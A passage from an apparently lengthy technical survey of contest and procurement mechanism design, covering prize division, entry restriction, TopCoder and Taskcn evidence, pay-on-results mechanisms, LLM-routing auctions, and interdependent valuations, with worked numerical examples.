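| 0.6 | 180 | $225 | 0.6 | $375 |
| 0.8 (his own) | 320 | $400 | 0.8 | $400 |
| 1.0 | 500 | $625 | 1 | $375 |

Adding rivals makes the most skilled designers work harder and discourages the rest. When the number of designers rises from two to ten, a designer with skill 1.0 goes from submitting 500 points to 900. One with skill 0.8 drops from 320 points to 97, and one with skill 0.5 drops from 125 to about 1.

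### The cost of the losing entries

With n designers, the quality of the best entry averages (n − 1)/(2n) and the total quality of all entries averages (n − 1)/(n + 1). For two designers and a $1,000 prize, these averages are 250 and 333 points. As the number of designers grows, they approach 500 and 1,000, so about half of the total quality is in entries that the client can't use.

The client could instead ask designers how much quality they would deliver for $1,000, and let only the winner work. In a second-price version, the designer who promises the most wins and has to deliver the second-highest promise. A designer with skill s can deliver up to 1,000s points without a loss, and promises that much. With two designers, the lower skill averages one third, so the winner delivers 333 points on average. The contest produces the same total on average, but splits it between two logos. The totals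 are equal because of the revenue equivalence principle, under which two auctions that always pick the same winner raise the same amount on average, provided the weakest type earns nothing in either.

Chawla and colleagues prove that the best entry in a contest contains at least half of the total quality, however the designers' skills are distributed. Consider a designer who is abler than a fraction t of the population, so that he is the best of n with probability t^(n−1). Let g(t) be the average quality he would deliver if he won the second-price tender. By revenue equivalence, his contest entry has quality g(t)·t^(n−1). It wins with probability t^(n−1) and otherwise loses, so the average quality of the winning entry minus that of all the losing entries is

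n ∫ from 0 to 1 of g(t)·t^(n−1)·(2t^(n−1) − 1) dt

Without g(t), the integral would be 2/(2n − 1) − 1/n, which is positive. The integrand is negative for less able designers and positive for more able ones. Because g(t) rises with ability, it gives more weight to the positive part.

The client's best tender might also require a minimum quality. A contest with a suitable minimum then delivers at least half as much as that tender if the distribution of skill is regular, meaning that a designer's virtual value (the counterpart of the virtual cost used earlier) rises with his skill. For other distributions, Chawla and colleagues prove that the contest delivers at least a quarter as much. If the distribution is regular but the client doesn't know the distribution and sets no minimum, a contest with n designers delivers at least (n − 1)/(2n) as much, which is a quarter with two designers and 45%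 with ten.

These comparisons assume that the client can hold the winner of a tender to the quality he promised. She may not be able to do that for a logo, because no court could measure its quality. A contest only requires her to pick the entry she likes best.

### One prize or several

In 1902, Francis Galton asked how an organiser should divide £100 between a first and a second prize. He proposed a ratio of three to one but didn't explain what the organiser was trying to achieve. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, answer the question for an organiser who wants the highest total quality across all entries, such as a city that runs a gardening competition to improve its streets. If each extra point of quality is no harder for a contestant to add than the last, the organiser should offer a single prize. If each extra point is harder to add than the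 last, several prizes may be better.

Their main example has three contestants, each with a cost parameter c that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. When the cost per point is constant, x points cost c·x dollars. When it rises, suppose x points cost c·x²/1,000 dollars. The table gives the points submitted when the prizes add up to $1,000.

| | One prize of $1,000 | $632 and $368 | Two prizes of $500 |
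|---|---|---|---|
| Constant costs: ablest contestant (c = 0.5) | 1,545 | 860 | 614 |
| Constant costs: middling contestant (c = 0.75) | 301 | 392 | 425 |
| Constant costs: average entry | 455 | 404 | 386 |
| Rising costs: ablest contestant | 1,243 | 927 | 783 |
| Rising costs: middling contestant | 549 | 626 | 652 |
| Rising costs: average entry | 573 | 596 | 594 |

A second prize leads the most able contestant to do less, because he loses less by missing first prize, and a middling contestant to do more, because he can realistically win it. If each extra unit of work costs a contestant the same, the organiser loses more work from the most able contestant than she gains from the others. If each extra unit costs more than the last, the most able contestant's final units are expensive, and shifting some of the prize money away from him raises the total. Moldovanu and Sela find that the best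 split in this case is about 63 to 37. This split yields only 4% more work than a single prize, and two equal prizes do almost as well.

An entry fee would keep out the weaker contestants whom a second prize encourages. In the example with rising costs, any fee lowers the total from a single-prize contest, while a second prize raises it.

A buyer who can use only the best entry has less reason to divide the prize. Chawla and colleagues prove that a single prize gives her the best top entry of any fixed division when costs are constant. They contrast this with the software site TopCoder, which gave two thirds of the reward to the best submission and one third to the runner-up.

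### Setting a minimum quality

Netflix offered a million dollars to any team whose algorithm beat its own film recommendations by 10%. A minimum like this discourages weak entrants but makes the others submit more than they otherwise would. For the logo contest, Chawla and colleagues find that the best minimum is 1/(n + 1) of the prize, or 333 points with two designers and a $1,000 prize. With this minimum, the designer with skill 0.8 submits 487 points instead of 320. Designers with skill below 0.58 stay out, and one time in three both do, leaving the client with no logo. Counting those failures as zero, the best entry still averages 333 points, compared with 250 without a minimum.

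The gain from setting a minimum shrinks as the number of designers grows. With ten designers, the best minimum is only 91 points, and it raises the average best entry from 450 to 455.

*Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) considers rules that set a reward between 0 and 1 for each level of performance. For contests it calls robust, the best rule has at most two steps, so the organiser needs at most two thresholds.

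### Choosing who may enter

The buyer can also limit who enters. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) responds to generative AI, which lets people produce code, designs and text quickly. It reports that competition on the contest sites Kaggle and Freelancer increased sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and that evaluating every entry becomes slow and costly. In its model, the buyer can rank registrants by ability, for instance from their past results. She admits only the most able few and publishes a cut-off, the ability of the best person she turned away.

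If costs are constant, she gets the best top entry by admitting two finalists and offering one prize. For the logo contest, the average best entries are as follows:

| Designers | Open to all | With the best minimum quality | Two finalists and a published cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 417 | 458 |
| 10 | 450 | 455 | 553 |
| 100 | 495 | 495 | 654 |

Each finalist knows that his rival is at least as able as the cut-off, so he can't win with a modest entry. With one prize, total quality is the same for any number of finalists, but more of it goes into the winning entry when there are two. As the number of designers grows, the best entry approaches 667 points, which is 4/3 of what an open contest gets. The organiser doesn't have to judge ability perfectly, since numerical experiments gave similar results when her assessments contained errors.

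In an earlier version, *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues kept the cut-off secret. They also recommended two finalists, but they calculated that the gain over an open contest grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of registrants. That cannot be right if ability has an upper limit, as they assume. Contestants who are free to do nothing won't spend more on average than the prizes are worth, so a $1,000 prize can't buy more than 1,000 points from designers who produce at most one point per dollar. A large open contest already gets a best entry of about 500 points, so restricting entry can at most roughly double it. With a published cut-off, the gain stays within this limit, and Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper proves that an equilibrium always exists.

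A buyer who can't judge ability might auction places in the contest. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, found that two contestants are best for a large class of research tournaments, which makes it important to choose the right two. They also found that ordinary auctions often fail to select them.

Suppose that three designers have skills of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and that finalists learn each other's skill before they start. If the two ablest meet in the final, the weaker one would lose money on an entry of more than 900 points even if it won. The abler one could produce 900 points for $900, and in equilibrium he makes $100 on average while his rival breaks even. The best entry averages 585 points. If the designers with skills of 1.0 and 0.5 meet instead, the abler one makes $500 on average and the best entry averages only 292 points.

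The client therefore wants the designer with skill 0.9 in the final. But a place there is worth nothing to that designer if he has to face the most skilled designer, so he won't bid more for it than the least skilled designer would. More generally, an agent in an ordinary auction bids what a place is worth to him when he only just gets in. A skilled agent who only just gets in will face even more skilled rivals, so he may bid no more than a weaker agent.

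Fullerton and McAfee propose an all-pay auction for places in the contest, with an interim prize for everyone who gets in. Suppose the client pays each of the two finalists $50 on top of the main prize. In an ordinary auction, all three designers would bid $50 for a place, so she would learn nothing about their abilities. In an all-pay auction, they pay their bids even if they don't get in, so each bids $50 times his chance of being among the two ablest. If each believes his rivals' skills are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the bids are $50, $49.50 and $37.50, and the two ablest designers get in. On average, the bids add up to the two interim prizes, so choosing the finalists costs the client nothing.

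### When luck affects quality

In the logo example, quality depends only on skill and effort. The most skilled designer could therefore have produced the best logo alone, and the other designers' work was wasted. Cavallo and Jain (2012), in *Efficient Crowdsourcing Contests*, argue that having several people do the same job makes sense only if quality depends partly on luck and a deadline prevents the buyer from trying them one after another.

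Suppose any designer can spend $100 to make a logo whose value to the client is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $2,500. One logo is worth $1,250 on average, and the best of m logos is worth $2,500 × m/(m + 1). A fourth designer raises the average value of the best logo by $125, which is more than the $100 spent. A fifth would raise it by only $83, so four designers should work.

A single prize of $400 can achieve this. Each of the four has one chance in four of winning, which just covers his $100 cost. A fifth would have one chance in five, worth $80, so he stays out. In *Winner-Take-All Crowdsourcing Contests with Stochastic Production* (2013), Cavallo and Jain prove that a single prize has an efficient equilibrium in several standard cases like this, though inefficient equilibria may also exist. A single prize can't work when only one agent should take part, because an agent who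 knew he was the only entrant would win with any entry and would cut his effort.

All the designers in this example are equally skilled. Cavallo and Jain prove that when skill is private, no mechanism can always be efficient, balance its budget and leave every agent willing to take part once he knows his skill. If agents must commit before they learn their skill, a mechanism can be efficient, balance its budget and leave them willing to commit. Their efficient mechanisms pay everyone who works, so the losers don't bear the cost of their entries.

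### When the judge makes mistakes

Luck can also affect how the buyer ranks the entries. *Implementing Optimal Outcomes in Social Computing* (Ghosh and Hummel, 2012) studies question-and-answer websites that give more points to the best answer than to the others. Points cost the site nothing, so it can aim for the outcome it would get if users did whatever was best for the site. If the quality of an answer depends only on what the user knows, the site can achieve this by choosing the two rewards suitably. If quality also depends on effort, no choice of rewards achieves it when the site ranks the answers perfectly.

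The difficulty is clearest for the least able user who contributes. Under perfect ranking, he wins only if nobody else answers, and then even a careless answer wins, so extra effort gains him nothing. If the site sometimes ranks answers wrongly, a better answer improves his chances, and Ghosh and Hummel show that the site may then be able to get the outcome it wants.

But mistakes aren't always useful. In a Tullock contest, each agent's chance of winning is his share of the total quality, so the better entry often loses. The table compares the total quality that two designers produce on average when they know each other's skill and compete for $1,000.

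| Skills | Best entry always wins | Tullock contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 55 | 91 |

When two designers are badly matched, scoring above 100 points isn't worth the effort for the weaker one, even if it would win the prize. Under exact ranking, where the best entry always wins, the stronger designer therefore never needs to score more than 100. In a Tullock contest, where a better entry only improves the odds, every additional point raises the stronger designer's chance of winning. Well-matched designers compete harder when the best entry is sure to win.

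### Tests in the laboratory and on Taskcn

In laboratory all-pay auctions, people usually bid more than the theory predicts. *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reviews these experiments. In most experiments where players know how much the others value the prize, they overbid at first and bid less with experience. In an experiment with private values, players with high values bid aggressively and those with low values bid timidly, but total bids still exceeded the prediction.

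Liu, Yang and colleagues then ran a field experiment on Taskcn, a Chinese website where users submit finished work and the client picks a winner. In June 2009 they posted 120 translation tasks and 28 programming tasks, and randomly set each reward at 100 or 300 yuan (about $15 or $44). For two thirds of the translation tasks, they also posed as a user and submitted a strong translation early. Other users could read it, so it acted as an informal minimum standard of quality. Raters who didn't know the purpose of the experiment scored the entries from 1 to 7.

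The translation tasks attracted 3,671 entries, but users had copied or machine-translated all but 533 of them. The table shows the estimated effect of each treatment on the translations, controlling for task difficulty and when the task was posted.

| | Raising the reward from 100 to 300 yuan | Planting a strong early entry |
|---|---|---|
| Entries per task | +9.7 | −1.4 (not significant) |
| Valid entries per task | +2.9 | −1.3 |
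| Average score of valid entries | +0.33 | −0.62 |
| Score of the best entry | +0.29 (weakly significant) | −0.53 |

Larger rewards also attracted more programming entries, about six per task instead of four, but didn't significantly improve them.

The results for rewards only partly fit the theory. In the all-pay model without a minimum, a larger prize makes every agent submit better work but doesn't change how many take part. On Taskcn, more people took part when the reward was higher, but Liu, Yang and colleagues found that the same user's valid entries were no better. The larger reward seems to have improved quality mainly by attracting better translators. The model leaves out this effect because its agents have only one contest to enter.

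The planted entry had the opposite effect. Experienced users tended to avoid tasks that already had a strong translation, and those who entered anyway submitted worse work than they did elsewhere. The planted translations were about as good as the eventual winners, with average scores of 4.36 and 4.33. The best minimum can be much lower than that. In the logo contest with five designers, it is 167 points, while the average best entry scores 417. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a very high, visible standard drives away the people a client most wants than evidence against setting a minimum quality. Liu, Yang and colleagues cite a similar finding from TopCoder, where highly rated developers tended to register early and so deterred others.

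### Field size and ability on TopCoder

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) uses 9,661 software contests on TopCoder to study how many competitors a buyer should admit. Extra competitors reduce everyone's incentive to work, as in the logo contest, but they make it more likely that someone finds an exceptionally good solution. The loss of effort mattered more for problems with little uncertainty about how to solve them. For highly uncertain problems, adding competitors weakened incentives less and improved the overall result.

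These results suggest that the advice to admit two finalists applies to routine work, where ability and effort largely determine quality. The model behind that advice leaves out luck, and luck makes extra competitors valuable for uncertain problems.

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) looked at how contestants of different abilities responded to a larger field. They studied 2,775 contestants in 755 TopCoder contests, to which the site had assigned people at random. Most contestants did worse when there were more rivals, but the most skilled did better. The logo formula has the same pattern:

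| Designer's skill | Quality with 5 designers | Quality with 10 designers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 472 | 314 |
| 0.99 | 761 | 814 |

Under the formula, only designers with skill above about 0.98 submit better work when the field grows from five to ten. A larger field can therefore improve the best entry even though most entrants do less. A sales manager who runs a contest to raise her whole team's sales would want a smaller field, or several separate contests, because she needs the average salespeople to keep trying.

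## Paying after the value of the work is known

A contest lets the buyer see the work before she pays for it, but the losers work for nothing. She can avoid that waste by choosing one agent first and settling his pay once she knows how the job turned out. This is most useful when agents differ in how likely they are to succeed, as the two influencers did in the earlier example.

Suppose a success is worth $100 to the buyer and a failure is worth nothing. Firm A succeeds nine times in ten, and an attempt costs it $20. Firm B succeeds half the time, and an attempt costs it $10. After costs, an attempt by A is worth 0.9 × $100 − $20 = $70 on average, and one by B is worth $40. The buyer would like to hire A, but only the firms know their own probabilities and costs.

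She could hire whichever firm claims the highest probability of success and pay it a fixed bonus if it succeeds. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) begins by showing that this rule fails. With a bonus of $50, A expects a profit of $25 from the job and B expects $15. Both want the job and neither is penalized for overstating its chances, so both say they are certain to succeed.

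### Why a fee that ignores the result fails

The usual remedy for misreporting is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction. It pays the winner the amount that, according to the reports, the winner's participation adds to everyone else's welfare. If both firms are honest, A wins and receives $90 − $40 = $50, the buyer's expected value from A minus the surplus available from B. If B instead claims to be certain of success, it appears to offer a surplus of $90 against A's $70, so it wins and receives $100 − $70 = $30 for an attempt that costs it $10. The buyer then gets $50 of value on average and keeps $20 after paying B.

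In the gate auction, a painter's type affected only his own cost, and three coats were worth the same to the buyer whoever applied them. Porter and colleagues point out that here the buyer's value depends on both who wins and the winner's true type. The mechanism calculates the fee from a value the winner reported, so the winner exaggerates.

No other fee that ignores the result works either. A third firm with A's cost of $20 and B's probability of one half would receive the same fee and bear the same cost as A for any given report. It would therefore be just as willing as A to make A's report, and the buyer could never tell them apart.

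### Paying the realised value

Porter and colleagues make the payment depend on what happens. Their mechanism for a single task works as follows:

1. Each firm reports its probability of success p and its cost c, and the buyer gives it a score of 100p − c.
2. The firm with the highest score does the job, as long as its score is positive.
3. The winner receives the realised value, which is $100 or nothing, less the runner-up's score. If there is no rival with a positive score, she deducts nothing.

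| | Both firms honest | B claims a probability of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | A | B |
| Runner-up's score | 40 | 70 |
| Payment after a success | $60 | $30 |
| Payment after a failure | −$40 | −$70 |
| Winner's average profit | $30 | −$30 |
| Buyer keeps, whatever happens | $40 | $70 |

The winner's average profit is its true surplus, 100p − c, minus the runner-up's score, which it cannot influence. A firm therefore wants to win exactly when its true surplus exceeds the highest score among the other firms, and an honest report achieves that whatever the others report. The same reasoning applies to a second-price auction, and if every firm were certain to succeed, the mechanism would be a second-price auction in which the buyer never pays more than $100.

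The firms have a reason to get their scores right, but not to report the probability and cost behind them accurately. A could claim a probability of 0.8 and a cost of $10 and still score 70. It would also win on the same terms with any score above 40. A buyer who wants accurate forecasts for some other purpose needs to pay for them separately. According to *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Boutilier showed in 2011 how to make honest forecasting strictly better for experts when the buyer acts on what they say. The buyer compensates them for the effects of the decision and adds a strictly proper score, a payment that is highest on average only for an honest forecast.

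The payment also deals with hidden effort, because the winner always gets $100 more for a success than for a failure and so gains the full value of anything it does to improve its chances. If A could save $5 by skipping some tests, and this cut its probability of success to 0.8, it would lose $10 on average. Misreporting as well wouldn't help, since the deduction from A's payment depends only on its rival. Porter and colleagues note that their results for this mechanism still hold if firms can fail on purpose.

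The mechanism picks the best firm, but it isn't designed to maximise the buyer's profit, which depends on the runner-up. In the earlier example, the two influencers offered surpluses of $0 and $45. The better one would receive $100 after a success and nothing after a failure, leaving the brand with no profit on average. The brand could earn $30 by setting a minimum score of 30, but it would then hire nobody if the best influencer's surplus were below $30.

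A carries all the risk, so the buyer keeps $40 whether the job succeeds or fails. If it fails, A loses $60, including its own costs, so A must be able to bear that loss. The buyer and A must also agree on whether the job succeeded and what a success is worth.

### Several tasks

When a buyer has several separate tasks whose values add up, she can run the mechanism once for each task. In an example from Porter and colleagues, a company has two projects, worth $300 and $200, and two contractors who could do either.

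| Project | Contractor 1: cost, probability, score | Contractor 2: cost, probability, score |
|---|---|---|
| Worth $300 | $100, 0.8, 140 | $80, 0.7, 130 |
| Worth $200 | $100, 0.8, 60 | $90, 0.9, 90 |

Contractor 1 takes the larger project, receives $170 if the project succeeds and pays $130 if it fails, for an average profit of $10. Contractor 2 takes the smaller project, receives $140 if it succeeds and pays $60 if it fails, for an average profit of $30. The company keeps $130 + $60 = $190 in every case.

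Porter and colleagues prove that in such settings the mechanism makes honesty a dominant strategy, its allocation maximises total surplus, and neither honest agents nor the buyer expect to lose.

The buyer is no longer protected from a loss when she needs both tasks done. Suppose two tasks are worth $3 together and nothing separately. One agent can do only the first task and another can do only the second. Each always succeeds and has a cost of either $0 or $2. If one agent's cost is $2 and the other's is $0, the work is worth doing, so the buyer must pay at least $2 to the agent whose cost is $2. An agent with no cost could claim a cost of $2, so she must pay him at least $2 as well. When neither agent has a cost, she therefore pays at least $4 for work worth $3. The mechanism above would pay each agent $3 in that case, because the work would be worth nothing without him.

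Another difficulty arises when one agent can't start until another has finished. Suppose a package can travel by a direct route that succeeds one time in ten, or by a route with two stages, each of which succeeds half the time. Delivery is worth $20, and each attempt at the direct route or at a stage costs $1. Agent 1 owns the direct route and the first stage of the other, and agent 2 owns the second stage. After costs, the two-stage route yields $3.50 on average, since nobody pays for the second stage if the first fails, and the direct route yields $1.

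If both agents are honest, the buyer chooses the two-stage route. Agent 2 receives $18 if the package arrives and pays $2 if it doesn't, even if agent 2 never got the package. It makes $2.50 on average. But if agent 1 said that the first stage works half the time when it never works, agent 2 would always lose $2. It would do better to say that its own stage never works, so that the buyer uses the direct route. Agent 2's best report therefore depends on whether agent 1 was honest.

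Porter and colleagues prove what is possible in each case. The impossibility results apply whenever there are at least two agents and two tasks.

| Value to the buyer | Some tasks depend on others | Result when honesty must be a dominant strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks add up | No | All four properties hold |
| Tasks matter in combination | No | The buyer may lose money, but the other three hold |
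| Tasks add up | Yes | No mechanism has all four |
| Tasks matter in combination | Yes | No mechanism has the other three, even if the buyer may lose money |

When tasks depend on each other, they settle for ex post truthfulness. They calculate each payment from what every agent actually achieved instead of from the probabilities the others reported. This version chooses the best allocation, and no honest agent expects a loss, though the buyer may still lose money. They couldn't extend it to deliberate failure, because an agent with several linked tasks might fail at an early one to avoid the cost of the later ones.

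### When the buyer can check costs

If the buyer can verify afterwards what each agent spent, she can protect the agents from large losses without expecting to lose money herself. In Porter and colleagues' mechanism, she reimburses the actual cost and adds a bonus equal to a small share of the total surplus the project produced.

Suppose the buyer gives A and B a 5% share each. If A does the job and succeeds, the surplus is $80, so A gets its $20 back plus $4. If A fails, the surplus is −$20 and A gets $19. A's profit averages $3.50, and the most it can lose is $1. B receives the same average bonus for doing nothing. If B claimed a probability of 0.95 and won, the surplus would average only $40 and its bonus only $2, so B has no reason to take the job from A. The buyer keeps $63 on average, compared with $40 under the auction, but she carries most of the risk, keeping $72 after a success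 and losing $18 after a failure. She can bring her average as close as she likes to $70 by shrinking the bonuses. Another version deducts from the surplus what the other firms could have produced without the firm being paid, so firms that aren't needed earn nothing on average.

This works because the agents' interests differ from the buyer's only in scale, which doesn't matter when an agent has nothing to lose by being honest. The scale would matter if A bore a burden that no audit could detect. Suppose A's managers could save themselves $5 worth of trouble by letting the chance of success fall from 0.9 to 0.6. On average, A would lose $30 under the auction but only $1.50 of bonus here. A contract with such a small bonus is very low-powered and has the same weakness as cost reimbursement.

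Conitzer and Vidali (2014), in *Mechanism Design for Scheduling with Uncertain Execution Time*, avoid fines in a different setting, where the job will eventually be finished but nobody knows how long it will take. Each machine's owner knows only the odds of finishing in each hour, and the buyer may move the job between machines. If payments depend only on the reported odds, owners can gain by overstating them or by not running the machine at all.

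Conitzer and Vidali instead pay only the owner of the machine that finishes the job. The payment is the average cost of the time that the other machines would still have needed. Suppose machine time costs $10 an hour, and in each hour machine 1 has a 50% chance of finishing while machine 2 has a 25% chance. Machine 1 should do the whole job, and its owner receives $40 at the end, since machine 2 would have needed four hours on average. Machine 1 needs two hours on average, so its owner makes an average profit of $20. If the owner of machine 2 exaggerated its chance of finishing and got the job, he would receive $20 for work that costs him $40 on average.

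Conitzer and Vidali prove that honest reports and full effort form an ex post equilibrium, provided that a machine never becomes more likely to finish as it runs longer. Payments are never negative, though an owner can still make a loss if the job runs long. Fines are unnecessary because the owner of a slow machine already bears the cost of the extra hours.

### Why the buyer and the agents must be risk-neutral

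Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2016), in *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation*, asked how far the method extends. They allow any agent to care about any task, so that a passenger, for example, can value a driver's success. They prove that paying on results is ex post truthful if and only if everyone is risk-neutral about whether the tasks succeed. In symbols, each person's value v must satisfy

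v(p) = p·v(1) + (1 − p)·v(0)

for each agent's probability of success p, with the other probabilities held fixed. They call this property multilinearity. An uncertain job must be worth exactly the average of what its possible results are worth.

Suppose instead that the buyer dislikes uncertainty so much that a chance p of a $100 success is worth only 100p² to her. Firm C succeeds with probability 0.8 at a cost of $20, so it offers a surplus of 64 − 20 = 44. Firm D succeeds with probability 0.6 at no cost and offers 36, so she would rather hire C. But if D claims a probability of 0.7, its score rises to 49 and it wins. It then receives $56 after a success and pays $44 after a failure, so it makes $16 on average. D gains by exaggerating because the buyer chooses according to p², but D's average payment is 100p − 44, which is positive at its true probability of 0.6.

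The "only if" part of the theorem covers all possible combinations of agents. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which one agent's value depends on the square of another's probability and still nobody gains by lying. But they prove that for any such value, somebody would gain by lying under some combination of other agents.

Agents must also be risk-neutral about their own pay. A risk-averse firm would value A's contract at less than its average profit of $30, because the pay differs by $100 between success and failure.

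Zhao and colleagues find that honest agents are guaranteed not to make an expected loss by taking part if and only if nobody is harmed by tasks in which he has no part. In one of their examples, about ride-sharing, Bob dislikes the idea of Tom and Alice travelling together. He may end up worse off even if the mechanism puts Alice in his car, because it charges him for the ride that Tom and Alice could have shared.

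They also consider cases in which an agent's own estimate of its reliability isn't enough and its former customers have useful opinions too. The buyer can combine these opinions into a single probability, and the method still works if and only if the formula is multilinear in them, as a weighted average or a product is.

### When the buyer's test makes mistakes

So far the buyer has known for certain whether the job succeeded. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) studies a buyer who sends each query to one of several language models and has an imperfect test of the answers. Each provider bids a probability and a cost. The winner receives the value of a good answer if the test accepts its answer, minus the runner-up's score.

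A provider therefore bids according to its chance of passing the test, whether or not its answers are good. If A's work were good 90% of the time but passed 95% of the time, A would score 75 instead of 70. Its average profit would rise from $30 to $35, and the buyer would keep $35 instead of $40. If the test were lenient enough, the buyer could lose money. Chen and colleagues show that she avoids a loss if the test is stricter than she is on average, or if the runner-up's score is large enough to cover the test's likely errors.

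Errors by the test, or by providers predicting its verdict, may also lead the buyer to choose the wrong provider. The resulting loss in surplus is at most proportional to the size of these errors. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy if a provider can learn nothing from rival bids about whether its own answer will pass the test. If rival bids could change its estimated chance of passing by at most 0.05, it could gain at most $5 by lying in its bid for a $100 job.

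On RouterBench, a collection of answers from 11 older models including GPT-4 and Claude 2, the auction gave better quality for the money than five centralised methods on all six sets of questions. Its lead over the best rival ranged from 0.03 to about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Each simulated provider bid what a trained predictor estimated, so the experiment tests how well the auction chooses models, but not whether real providers would bid honestly.

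### When agents know things that matter to one another

The hidden probability of success makes values interdependent, since what A knows affects what the job is worth to the buyer. *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1999) shows how hard such cases are if payments can depend only on what agents report before the decision.

Suppose a state is awarding the right to drill for oil. The oil is worth the same to either of two firms, but each also has an advantage of its own, such as a nearby pipeline. Firm 2's advantage is worth 15. Only firm 1 has tested the land, and only firm 1 knows what its own advantage is worth.

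| What firm 1 knows | Worth to firm 1 | Worth to firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil worth 20, own advantage 10 | 30 | 35 |
| Oil worth 10, own advantage 20 | 30 | 25 |

The right should go to firm 2 in the first case and to firm 1 in the second. But firm 1 values the right at 30 in both cases, so it finds any given offer equally attractive in both, and no set of rules can get it to behave differently in one case than in the other. In a similar example, Jehiel and Moldovanu show that the problem remains even if one firm's information only slightly affects the other's value.

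Their main theorem covers agents who have one piece of information about each possible decision. Suppose a firm has a report on each of two projects, only one of which can go ahead. Each point in either report is worth $1 to the firm, and each point in the report on project 1 is also worth $1 to other people. Those people's own information adds $6 to the value of project 2.

| Firm's reports on projects 1 and 2 | Firm prefers project 1 by | Total value of project 1 | Total value of project 2 |
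|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | $1 | $12 | $11 |
| 4 and 3 | $1 | $8 | $9 |

The firm's own preference is the same in both rows, but the best project differs. Avoiding this requires that a point about one project make up for a point about another at the same rate for the firm as for everyone together. Jehiel and Moldovanu call this a congruence condition. It holds when each agent's information matters only to himself or matters equally to everyone, but it fails for almost all other values.

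The result applies to Bayesian truthfulness, the weakest of the three grades, and doesn't require the budget to balance. It assumes that agents' information is statistically independent. Earlier work had shown that a designer can sometimes use correlated information to induce honesty, though the payments may be unlimited.

Efficiency is easier to achieve when each agent has only one piece of information. A truthful and efficient mechanism then exists if the decisions whose value to an agent rises most with good news are also the ones whose total value to everyone rises most. Jehiel and Moldovanu construct such a mechanism, with payments that don't depend on how common each type is.

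### Asking for payoffs afterwards

Mezzetti (2003), in *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations*, noticed that these results leave out what agents learn after the decision. Once the state has awarded the drilling right, the winner finds out how much oil there is. Mezzetti's designer therefore asks for reports twice. Agents first report what they know, and she makes the decision. They then report how much they gained from it, and she settles the payments.

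In one of his examples, the only private information is how much oil a tract holds. Firm 1 knows the amount, but it matters more to firm 2. Firm 1 earns 2 for each unit of oil, while firm 2 earns 4 a unit but has a fixed cost of 2.

| | Poor tract (0.5 units) | Rich tract (1.5 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's profit from drilling | 1 | 3 |
| Firm 2's profit from drilling | 0 | 4 |

Firm 1 should drill a poor tract and firm 2 a rich one. With a single stage, the state would have to pay firm 1 at least 3 to give up a rich tract. But it can't pay more than 1, or firm 1 would also give up a poor tract by claiming it was rich.

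In Mezzetti's mechanism, if firm 1 says the tract is rich, it gives up the tract and later receives whatever profit firm 2 reports. If the tract is rich, firm 1 receives 4, more than the 3 it could make by drilling. If the tract is poor, calling it rich would bring firm 1 0 instead of 1, so it reports that the tract is poor. Firm 2 pays what its profit should be according to firm 1's first report. If firm 1 is honest, firm 2 pays 4 for the rich tract, and the state's budget balances.

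In general, each agent receives the sum of the payoffs that the others report, less a charge that the agent can't affect. The agent's interests then match the group's. If the agents are risk-neutral, the payoffs only have to be right on average and don't have to reveal exactly what the other agents knew. Porter and colleagues' auction works the same way. The winner receives the buyer's realised value, less a charge set by its rivals' bids, but nobody has to report that value because everyone can see whether the job succeeded.

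Mezzetti proves that a two-stage mechanism can always achieve the efficient decision and can also balance the budget. It gives agents the right incentives to gather information beforehand, whereas single-stage mechanisms lead them to gather too much or too little. The designer can take the whole surplus if any lie that might benefit an agent would sometimes be detectable from the other agents' payoffs, because she can then threaten a penalty large enough to deter it.

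### The weakness of the second report

Firm 2's payment depends only on what firm 1 said in the first stage, so firm 2 is indifferent between lying and telling the truth about its profit. But firm 1's incentive to be honest depends on firm 2 reporting that profit truthfully. If firm 1 paid firm 2 a small bribe to report a profit of 10 instead of 4, the state would have to pay firm 1 the extra 6. Mezzetti notes that even without bribes, honesty isn't the only equilibrium.

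*Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) adds a penalty to make the second report strictly truthful. The penalty equals the square of the difference between the payoff an agent reports and the payoff that the first-stage reports imply. If firm 1 has honestly reported 1.5 units, firm 2's profit should be 4, and it would lose 1 by reporting 5.

The penalty creates a problem if firm 1 lies. Suppose firm 1 claims that the poor tract holds 1.5 units. Firm 2 drills and makes nothing, but would pay a penalty of 16 for reporting this. If firm 2 knows firm 1's claim, it will report a profit of 4, and firm 1 will receive 4 for a tract that was worth 1 to it. Nath and colleagues therefore keep the first-stage reports secret. When the reports are public, Mezzetti's original version does better, because firm 2 loses nothing by reporting its profit truthfully.

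Secrecy isn't always enough either. In this example, firm 2 can infer from winning the tract that firm 1 claimed more than one unit, which implies a profit of more than 2. If firm 2 finds no oil worth having, it will still report more than 2 to reduce the penalty, and firm 1 gains from its lie. Nath and colleagues' theorem shows that no agent gains by lying alone, but it assumes that the others still report their payoffs honestly after someone has lied.

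They designed the method mainly for repeated decisions, such as a hospital regularly sending scans to outside experts whose skill and workload change. In each period the agents report their types, the planner assigns the work, and the agents report their payoffs. The method is efficient if an agent's payoff depends only on the people working with him and is zero when he isn't chosen, and if each agent's type changes independently of the others'. They also report that Jehiel and others proved a stronger impossibility result in 2006. If payments and decisions are settled together, the only deterministic rules that are ex post truthful in general are those that always make the same decision.

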